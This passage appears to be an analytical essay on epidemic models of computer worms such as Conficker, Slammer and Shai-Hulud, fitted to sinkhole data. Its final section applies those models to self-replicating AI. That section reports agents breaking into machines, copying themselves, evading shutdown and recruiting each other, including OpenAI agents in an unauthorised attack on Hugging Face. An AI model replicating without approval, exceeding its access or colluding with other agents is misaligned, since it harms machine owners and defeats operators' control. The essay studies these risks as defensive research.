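Asghari and colleagues conceded that ambiguous parameters are not a problem for predicting an outbreak. This is true as long as the competing parameter sets give the same curve, so a forecaster who wants next month's total doesn't need to know which set is correct. Over several years, however, sets that fitted the past equally well can give very different forecasts, as happened in a later study of the same data.

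### Equally good fits with opposite forecasts

Märtens, Asghari and colleagues, in *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution*, kept the SIS model but let the removal rate change over time:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a) − γ(t)a.

They represented the total removal up to time t by a polynomial. For the worldwide count, cubic and quartic polynomials both gave an adjusted R² of 0.99, but so did the ordinary SIR model, which has fewer parameters. Letting the removal rate change was more useful in smaller areas. The model with a changing rate fitted better than SIR in most of 40 countries, and it could follow a second rise in infections on one provider's network, which the SIR model cannot produce.

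The table shows what each version implies after the data end in September 2014, calculated from the published coefficients. It assumes that both rates then stay at their final values. Märtens and colleagues did not make these forecasts.

| | Cubic version | Quartic version |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate K, per week | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Final removal rate, per week | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Long-run outcome | Settles at 17% of vulnerable machines | Dies out, eventually by 25% a year |

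One version therefore predicts that the worm survives permanently and the other that it dies out, although both fit nearly six years of data equally well. The 17% is unreliable because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain rates. Extending the polynomials themselves is even less sensible, because in the cubic version the removal rate falls to zero about two years after the data end and the worm spreads rapidly again.

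The fitted rates are also hard to interpret as properties of the worm. In both versions the removal rate is negative for roughly the first nine months, which would mean clean-up was creating infections. The negative rate compensates for a constant K that is too low to produce the early growth. The first-day model of Zhang and colleagues had a K of 0.87 per hour, or 146 per week, about 3,400 times the value in the cubic version. A single value of K therefore cannot describe both the outbreak and the years that followed.

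Märtens and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that many combinations of parameters produce similar trends, and that adding parameters to relax the assumptions makes the problem worse. They thought a way to measure the hidden rates directly was missing.

### Where did the infected machines come from?

Conficker may have declined slowly simply because many owners never cleaned their machines. If there were no new infections, a decay rate of 0.009 a week would mean that an infected machine stayed infected for another 111 weeks on average, a little over two years. Conficker made cleanup less likely by disabling Windows updates and antivirus products and blocking security websites. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored their warnings. In many countries, infections also fell more slowly than the market share of Windows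 XP and Vista, so people with infected machines were apparently slower than average to replace them.

Joe Stewart, a member of the Conficker Working Group, gave the same explanation in *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* (Lemos, 2016). He said people with old and often pirated systems had no motivation to fix them, so "we just have to wait for hard drive failure".

But the worm was also still spreading. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, analysed three weeks of data from computers running Microsoft's security software. Of the Conficker incidents, 60% involved passwords or the access rights of a logged-in user, 20% the original Windows flaw and 6% Autorun, the feature that runs programs from a newly connected USB drive. Another 15% were infections that predated the security software.

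The routes differed between homes and businesses. The table gives each route's share of the attacks that the software blocked.

| Computers attacked | Passwords and access rights | Windows flaw | Autorun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP, home | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Windows XP, business | 88% | 12% | – |
| Windows 7, home | 85% | – | 15% |
| Windows 7, business | 100% | – | – |

Windows 7 never had the flaw that Conficker was written to exploit, but the worm could still get in through a weak password. Zou and colleagues argued against the SIS model on the grounds that patched machines become immune. That argument fails for Conficker B, because patching closed only one of the several routes it used to spread.

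Batchelder and colleagues describe how Conficker reinfects computers inside an organisation. Antivirus software cleans a shared folder on a server, then an infected computer with permission to write to the folder copies the worm back. After a successful password attack, the worm also creates a scheduled task that tries to reinfect the computer at regular intervals. Administrators often traced the source to a backup system with weaker security, from which infected files returned to clean servers.

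These data show which routes the worm tried most often, but not which allowed it to persist, because most attacks failed and one infected machine can attack every computer on its network. The 92% figure for weak or stolen passwords that Microsoft (2012) publicised applied only to organisations. Most of the addresses in the sinkhole logs belonged to ordinary Internet providers (81% in 2010 and 75% in 2013 in countries without national centres). Reinfection inside large organisations is therefore unlikely to explain most of the total, although the logs undercount infected computers in companies because these often share one address.

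Newly vulnerable machines may have contributed too. Märtens and colleagues note that companies routinely restore computers from old copies of their disks, which can bring back a flaw they had patched. Sean Sullivan of F-Secure told Lemos that the company was finding more Conficker as it expanded into countries with poorer security. This is weak evidence of new infections, because F-Secure would also have found old infections on its new customers' computers.

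Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using only the total number of infected machines. In both versions of the model by Märtens and colleagues, an infection lasts about 30 weeks on average at the end of the data, and new infections replace most of the machines that owners clean. With no new infections, the average infection would last 111 weeks. Researchers could tell the difference by following individual machines, but most sinkhole records identify them only by addresses that change.

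### Low levels and steady levels

Kephart and White had studied the persistence of computer viruses with the SIS model in 1991. With constant rates and an initial infected share a₀, its solution is

a(t) = a₀a∞ / (a₀ + (a∞ − a₀)e^(−(K − γ)t)), where a∞ = 1 − γ/K.

The steady level a∞ explains how a virus can last indefinitely, but the model does not easily explain how one can last at a low level. For 0.1% of machines to stay infected, the removal rate must be 99.9% of the infection rate, so raising the removal rate by 1% would eradicate the virus.

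Researchers at IBM nevertheless saw low levels of infection. In *Computers and epidemiology*, Kephart, White and Chess (1993) found that viruses were far less common than many people had claimed. Kephart and White had already criticised the surveys behind such claims in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* and proposed a different way to measure prevalence. Their 1993 paper on measuring virus prevalence suggested that infections stayed rare in well-protected businesses because staff who found an infected machine also checked the machines around it. Such checks keep the level low without a fine balance between K and γ, because each discovery leads to several removals.

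Conficker's median peak of 0.1% of broadband subscribers is similar to these low levels, but it can be explained without a fine balance. Most computers were patched, protected by a firewall or running a system that the worm could not infect. If the worm peaked because it had run out of targets, as Asghari and colleagues believed, then it had infected a large share of the vulnerable machines.

Epidemiologists usually call an infection endemic when it persists at a roughly steady level. Conficker was endemic in this sense from the summer of 2009 until about the end of 2010. Its later decline of 37% a year is too fast to call steady, and a constant-rate SIS model that starts with few infections cannot produce it. For the Internet as a whole after 2010, "slow extinction" is more accurate than "endemic".

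"Endemic" may still describe Conficker among the old machines that remained. If the vulnerable population shrinks, the number of infections can fall even while the infected share stays constant or rises. Where Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, infections per user of those systems increased. That doesn't prove that the infected share of vulnerable machines did not fall, because many XP and Vista machines had the patch and nobody counted the ones that didn't.

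### How Code Red and Slammer survived

Restarting a server removed both Slammer and Code Red, so the worms could survive for long only by reinfecting servers that owners had restarted without patching. Their reproduction number is sNT/2^32, where s is the probe rate, N is the number of servers still vulnerable and T is the average time between restarts.

A Slammer server sending 4,000 probes per second tries any given address once every 12.4 days on average. If servers run for 30 days between restarts and only ten vulnerable ones are left, the reproduction number is still about 24. Code Red, at 4.7 addresses per second, would need about 350 vulnerable servers to keep its reproduction number above one, and more once its monthly pauses are included. Filters would raise the number of servers each worm needs, but a fast worm can still survive in a very small population.

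Code Red and Slammer both persisted after their first outbreaks. Staniford and colleagues showed in 2002 that Code Red was still returning each month, well after the previous summer's outbreaks. Network monitors kept receiving Slammer's probes for about eight years, until the traffic dropped abruptly in March 2011. The security company Check Point reported another burst at the end of 2016. The SI model does not include restarts or patches, so it could not predict how the worms would behave in those years.

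### Projecting the decline to 2026

The median country's decay rate of 0.009 a week can be tested against later counts. The next table starts with one million infected machines at the end of 2014 and compares three cases: the median rate, a slower rate of 0.005, and a mixture in which half the machines decline at 0.005 and half at 0.013, for an average of 0.009.

| Date | 0.009 a week | 0.005 a week | Mixture | Addresses reported from sinkholes |
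|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2015 | 700,000 | 820,000 | 710,000 | Over 700,000 |
| June 2016 | 505,000 | 684,000 | 529,000 | About 600,000 |
| End of 2020 | 60,000 | 209,000 | 113,000 | – |
| End of 2026 | 4,000 | 44,000 | 22,000 | – |

The 2015 figure comes from DomainTools, and Lemos reported the 2016 figure from Conficker Working Group data. Both are close to the projections and suggest that the decline may have slowed to about 20% a year. But the comparison is loose because neither source gives the period counted, which can change the total greatly. During six weeks at the end of 2014, 12 million different addresses contacted the sinkholes, while Asghari and colleagues put the number of infected machines at nearly a million. If the 2015 and 2016 figures are daily totals, hourly averages would have been lower and the decline faster.

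A single rate is likely to predict too few infections over a decade. Machines that are cleaned promptly leave the infected population first, so the remaining ones are increasingly those that nobody cleans. The mixture and the single rate are within 5% of each other in June 2016, but by the end of 2026 the mixture leaves about six times as many infections. A forecaster with only the early data would have had great difficulty telling the two apart.

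Well-run networks cleaned up early. Jisc (2014), which runs the UK's academic network, switched off its own Conficker monitoring in February 2014 because it produced only a handful of alerts a day.

After 2016, the available figures are mostly antivirus detections, which are not comparable with sinkhole counts. CyberScoop (2017) reported that Trend Micro had counted more than a million detections that year. Around 2020, Bitdefender was still recording up to 150,000 a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*. This higher figure doesn't refute the projection of 60,000 infected machines for the end of 2020, because one infected machine can cause many detections on computers that block it.

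Detections can rise while infections fall. Microsoft's products detected Conficker on 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011, about 100,000 more than in the previous quarter, although the sinkhole counts were already declining. The rise may have occurred because more computers were running the software that reported the attacks. McRee (2013), in *Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report (SIRv14) released*, noted that Conficker's share of the threats reported by business computers fell by 37% between 2011 and late 2012. This figure matches the median annual decay by coincidence, because a share of all threats also depends on how common the other threats are.

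No comparable sinkhole count for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so the projection of 4,000 machines remains untested. NCSC Ireland's *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report* lists dozens of infections that Shadowserver's sinkholes identify, but not Conficker. This is not good evidence that Conficker has gone, because the list covers only one type of report and gives no numbers. The list does include Sality, an older program that also spreads between Windows machines. *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, September 2026) reported that an international police operation had disrupted Sality's network after 23 years.

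### Infections that sinkholes cannot see

Conficker has survived in industrial networks. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) describes it as still spreading through the flaw it used in 2008. Carhart and Hoff respond to incidents for Dragos, a company that secures industrial control systems. In a separate post, *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026*, Carhart (2026) wrote that companies installing network monitoring for the first time in years commonly find 10 to 70 different worms.

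The machines stay vulnerable because they are hard to replace, patch or protect. A refinery may still use a Windows XP control system from 2003, because replacing it would require a long shutdown, new certification and possibly millions of dollars. Even when the equipment's maker has approved a patch, the plant may be able to install it only once or twice a year. Modern security software often cannot run on such old systems. Switching off the file-sharing protocol that Conficker uses could cut operators off from the process they are controlling.

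Conficker can infect networks that have no Internet connection. It infected the isolated internal network of the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany, where officials suspected someone had accidentally brought it in on a USB drive, according to CyOTE (2025). The isolation did stop the worm from spreading to outside machines and attackers from reaching the infected ones.

Carhart and Hoff regularly see USB drives and contractors' laptops bring worms back into networks that companies have just cleaned. Some companies called Dragos only after two or three expensive cleanups had failed. The SIS model's central assumption, that a cleaned machine can immediately be infected again, is close to the truth in these networks. Infections from outside can also bring the worm back after it has died out completely, which neither the basic SIS model nor the basic SIR model allows.

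The growing number of requests for help that Dragos reports is weak evidence that infections are increasing. Carhart and Hoff attribute many of the requests to companies that have only now begun to look for infections, and Dragos knows only about the companies that contact it. The requests also cannot be added to the projection in the table, because a machine without Internet access never contacts a sinkhole. Both the figure of a million infections for 2014 and the estimate of 4,000 for 2026 leave out such machines.

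## What the worm record says about modelling AI systems that copy themselves

Code Red, Slammer and Conficker were small programs that attacked known flaws using methods their authors had fixed in advance. An AI replicator is an AI system that copies itself, or has itself copied, onto other machines without its operators' approval. Researchers have begun to describe AI systems with epidemic equations, but they have no AI outbreak on the scale of the three worms to test them against.

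### Evidence that AI systems can replicate

In 2024 the evaluation group METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat. In this scenario, AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools that let them take actions, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Agents at the time could do parts of this but not all of it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the parts of self-replication separately in its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench. The tasks covered obtaining computing power, getting hold of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several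 of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025), which presents another benchmark, still found significant obstacles to replication that persists.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that an agent given access to the target machine copied itself in 70% of trials. Air and colleagues made the agent break into the target first. Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights anyone can download, installed a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of three further machines on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The targets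 were easy, since each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where the targets were.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that works out an attack for each machine it targets (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. Every machine had at least one security flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

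The closest case to an outbreak outside a laboratory occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent investigation that found about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. These agents were already running when they joined, so the incident is evidence that agents can recruit each other, but not that they can copy themselves outside a laboratory.

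The evidence on whether AI systems will try to replicate is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but in another study more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. The main developers' safety policies have moved away from treating replication as a trigger for safeguards. Anthropic dropped it from its capability thresholds, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

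### Epidemic models of AI agents

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, applied the SIS model to malicious instructions that spread between agents. An infected agent stores the instructions in its settings and passes them on in ordinary conversation. Suppose it contacts k other agents in each cycle of interaction, a share v of these contacts succeeds, and owners clean a share g of infected agents per cycle. The infection and removal rates are then

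β = ln(1 + kv) and γ = −ln(1 − g),

and the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β. In 2,250 laboratory trials with five language models, average success rates ranged from 0.40 to 0.84. The other two values are assumptions. With k = 5 and g = 5%, the model projects that 95% to 97% of a population of 40,000 agents ends up infected.

With g at 50%, the projected level is still 37% to 58%, and *AgentWorm* concludes that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. The equations don't support that conclusion, because they imply that the infection dies out if g is above kv/(1 + kv), which is 67% for the most resistant of the five models and 81% for the least resistant. The paper also gives no length for a cycle, so owners might have an hour or a week to do the cleaning.

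Wu and colleagues modelled the spread of a harmful strategy, such as stealing the answers to a test. An agent's session can be susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered, and in the simplest case the reproduction number is

R₀ = λq/γ,

where λ is the rate at which an infected session passes material to others, q is the chance that a recipient adopts the strategy, and γ is the rate of recovery. In 20 test scenarios, agents took a forbidden action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases after receiving another agent's harmful work in progress. If q lies in that second range, R₀ is above one once an infected session reaches between 1.05 and 2.5 others before it recovers. But Wu and colleagues measured neither λ nor γ, and they did not observe a strategy spreading through a chain of agents. They warn against reading R₀ directly from their results.

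Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, dropped an assumption that all the worm models share, that each copy works alone. In their model, A agents make a joint attempt to gain resources. An attempt lasts a time τ and succeeds with probability p(A). Success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a share μ of the agents is lost during each attempt. This gives

τ dA/dt = A[κp(A) − μ]

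p(A) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(A/A₀)^−b,

where p₀ is the success rate of a test group of A₀ agents and b measures how much a larger group helps. The population grows only if p(A) is above μ/κ, so a small group can die out while a large group of identical agents takes off. In the SI model, by contrast, growth per infected machine is fastest at the very beginning.

In their example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but need a 20% success rate to grow in number. With b = 0.035, the population grows once it exceeds about 463 agents. Halving b raises this threshold to 13,400 agents, and doubling b lowers it to 86. OpenAI's published data on security-related tasks cover teams of up to 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that any current population is near such a threshold.

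Other researchers have let language models interact in simulations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates how malicious instructions spread through documents that people exchange and ask their assistants to read. In the larger simulations, the instructions reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight assistants. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Agent Smith, a simulation of up to a million agents in which one manipulated image spread exponentially to almost all of them.

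*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to what researchers did with the worms, fitting both the SIR and SIS models to the spread of alarm among simulated agents. The SIS model matched the persistent alarm better, but neither model could reproduce both phases of the curve with a single pair of rates. Similarly, no single infection rate could describe both Conficker's first day and its later years.

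All this work is theory, projection or simulation, and none of the models has been tested against a real outbreak. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade Research, Air and colleagues' organisation, built a public simulator to extrapolate its laboratory results to the real world, but that simulator is also untested against a real outbreak.

### Shai-Hulud and other package worms

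Recent worms that spread through software packages are the best current evidence of how fast self-copying programs can spread outside a laboratory. Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025 on npm, a public registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the packages they maintained, which could then infect anyone who installed them.

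UpGuard dates the first infected package to 17:58 UTC on 14 September and reports at least 187 by 16 September, when the spread seemed to have slowed. Kaspersky's Securelist put the total at more than 500. A second wave followed in November. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* found over 18,000 public repositories of stolen data and cites reports of up to 28,000. It also notes that one developer could account for several repositories. Counting repositories therefore overstates the number of victims, just as counting IP addresses did for Code Red when infected machines changed address.

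On 11 May 2026, attackers released a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that 84 malicious files appeared across 42 packages within six minutes. By the end of the day, the team had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, and copycat attacks followed.

Nobody appears to have published an epidemic model fitted to these outbreaks. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) argues that defenders need to analyse how compromises spread through software, but it draws on Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used component. The flaw was still causing problems years after its disclosure.

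A simple fit would be difficult because packages can be infected many at a time. One stolen account can expose every package its owner maintains, and the November version of Shai-Hulud could infect up to 100 per victim. If Shai-Hulud grew exponentially from one package to 187, its doubling time was between four and seven hours, depending on what time on 16 September the count was made. For Mini Shai-Hulud, growth from one package to 42 in six minutes would mean a doubling every 67 seconds, yet the number doubled only twice more during the rest of the day. The first jump came from a single compromised publishing system, so it is weak evidence of how fast the worm spread from one victim to the next.

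Defenders also removed these worms differently from Conficker. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* reports that the infected packages were taken down and that npm tightened its publishing rules. A registry can withdraw a package for everyone at once, while Conficker remained on each machine until the owner cleaned or replaced it. Defenders have so far also identified npm worms within hours or days, typically because the worms create so many new versions, according to Endor Labs' *Understanding NPM Worms and the Shai-Hulud Attack*.

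### Which of the worm models' assumptions hold for AI?

Slammer's spread slowed when its traffic filled network links, so the assumption of a constant infection rate no longer held. An AI system that copies its own weights would spread slowly from the start. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied is about 119 gigabytes, almost 300 million times the size of a Slammer packet. Sending it once over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than two and a half hours.

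Computing power can also limit spread. Guan and colleagues' worm spread linearly at first, not exponentially, and took about five days to reach half the network. After seven days it had reached 62% on average, while an SI curve that starts with one copy and passes through the same halfway point reaches about 80%. When Slammer had filled the network links, its total attack rate stayed the same however many machines were infected. The equation for that case, set to reach half the network in five days, also gives 62% after seven.

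Guan and colleagues did not make this comparison, and a match at one further point is weak evidence. A constant total rate is plausible because all the copies shared a pool of processors. But Guan and colleagues attribute the later slowdown partly to the machines that were hardest to break into, which would produce a similar curve.

An AI replicator's infection rate could also rise. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, it rises as the population grows, because the agents work together. More capable AI models would raise it too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks that AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have exceeded that trend. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable assumption for identical copies over a few hours, but a poor one over several months.

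The second assumption, a fixed vulnerable population, failed for Code Red because owners patched their servers between July and August. For a replicator that carries its own weights, N includes only machines that have a usable flaw, enough memory on their graphics processors (GPUs) and enough disk space. These hardware requirements currently make N much smaller than it would be for an ordinary worm using the same flaw. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle to replication in the wild.

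But N, the number of vulnerable machines, could also grow during an outbreak. The worm of Guan and colleagues read public advisories about three flaws disclosed after its language model's training data ended, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with those flaws. A machine may have several flaws, and a patch for one leaves the others open to the worm. Conficker B could also spread by routes that a patch didn't close, but its developers had to add those routes themselves.

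Not every infected machine needs a powerful processor. In the same experiment, only 5 of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs, and copies on the others sent their queries to an AI model running elsewhere. An epidemic model of this worm would need two populations, the machines it can reach and the machines that can run the AI model. Infecting more machines that can't run the AI model adds little speed if those that can are already busy, just as extra Slammer infections behind a full link added no probes.

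A replicator that pays for its computing needs no vulnerable machines. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for a server that can run the smaller models, so one copy would cost roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. The number of copies could grow only if each one, on average, earned more than it cost. This break-even point would be the threshold for growth, as a reproduction number of one is for worms, but it would depend on prices and on how quickly providers closed suspicious accounts, neither of which has a counterpart in the worm equations.

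Uniform mixing is the assumption least likely to hold. It failed for Code Red II and Conficker because both worms targeted nearby addresses more often. An AI replicator could also violate it by choosing targets for their hardware or by using passwords found on one machine to enter others in the same organisation. Guan and colleagues could not test how much this matters, because every machine on their network could reach every other. They expect dividing a network into small segments to slow such a worm.

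Contacts between agents are also very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated workplaces and households in which an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from others in the quietest settings and 4.6 in the busiest. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public systems for testing agents. One let supposedly separate agents exchange data under the default settings, while a similar system blocked this. A single average contact rate could therefore give a reproduction number below one for a whole population even if the number is well above one in some parts.

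Removal was the hardest rate to measure for Conficker, and the model of the worm's first day counted machines that went silent as recovered. No one has measured a removal rate for AI replicators. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes needed to make one copy with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. If each copy survives for ten days, it has to produce only one successor in that time to keep the population stable. At a success rate of one in three, this takes an average of three attempts on suitable machines.

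But the ten-day figure comes from a 2024 report on intrusions in general and may not apply to AI replicators. An owner might notice sooner that someone else was using an expensive GPU server, but large file transfers and heavy GPU use are routine in companies that work with AI. The removal rate would also depend on the kind of replicator. If copies relied on a commercial model, its provider could cut them all off at once, as npm did with infected packages. Guan and colleagues point out that a worm running an open-weight model on stolen machines has no central point where it could be cut off.

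Counting harmful actions would miss some infections. In the *AgentWorm* trials, some infected agents blocked the harmful command but still passed the instructions on. An observer who counted these agents as recovered because they did no harm would repeat the mistake that made Conficker seem to disappear.

Conficker's updates broke the last assumption, that the code stays the same. An AI replicator's weights may be more stable than Conficker's code. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying the weights produces a perfect copy, so evolution has no variation to act on. The paper instead explores whether very small models can train their offspring from written instructions, which can change from one generation to the next.

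The attack methods are less stable than the weights. The worm built by Guan and colleagues can edit its own program and devises a new attack for each target, so two copies with identical weights can have different success rates against the same machine. Instructions that agents pass to each other as text can also change, but so far this has tended to weaken them. In *AgentWorm*, each step in a chain succeeded 96% of the time when agents passed on a fixed package and 74% when they had to reproduce the instructions themselves.

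*Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents whose identity consists of a few text files and that use an outside model for reasoning. Such agents would be far easier to copy than model weights, and variation between copies could make them better at spreading. They would be unable to act if they lost access to every suitable model.

### Can the equations still bound an outbreak?

The best argument for using the equations is that they can give a useful rough limit even when a forecast is impossible. In the chain experiment of Air and colleagues, each step took about 54 minutes. If each copy works on one target at a time, a third of the attempts succeed, and suitable targets never run out, the number of copies grows by a third every 54 minutes and doubles about every 2 hours and 10 minutes. If every attempt succeeded, it would double every 54 minutes. Searching for targets would slow a real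 outbreak, but copies that worked on several targets at once could speed it up.

The calculation also requires the time per attempt, the success rate, the number of suitable machines and how long a copy survives. Researchers can measure the first two in a laboratory and estimate the third by surveying servers. Before Slammer, a similar calculation from the probe rate and the number of vulnerable servers would have predicted early growth to within a factor of two. The margin of error would be wider for an AI replicator because the success rate depends so much on the target. In Air and colleagues' tests, the success rate of one Qwen model fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, where the flaws were different.

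The objection is that an adaptive replicator has no stable parameters to estimate. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the success rate of successive versions of Claude Opus on the same test rose from 6% to 81%. Using the older figure for the newer model would have underestimated its infection rate by a factor of more than 13, if that rate is proportional to the share of attempts that succeed. This is a serious problem for forecasts made months ahead. It matters less within a single outbreak of identical copies, although their success rate could change within days if new flaws are published or the copies share what they discover.

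Letting the rates vary over time would make the equations more realistic but not necessarily more useful. Two such models fitted the Conficker data equally well but had opposite implications for the worm's survival. If an AI system adapted as it copied itself, modellers would have even more freedom to fit past data. Forecasters would need fresh measurements throughout an outbreak, like those the early-warning systems designed after Slammer would have provided.

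Those measurements would be hard to get with the instruments that recorded the worms. A replicator that selects its targets has no reason to contact a network telescope and need not look up predictable domain names as Conficker did. Package worms were visible because they had to put their copies in a public registry. Replicators that used commercial models or rented servers would leave records with the providers, but copies running open-weight models on hijacked machines might be visible only to the owners of those machines.
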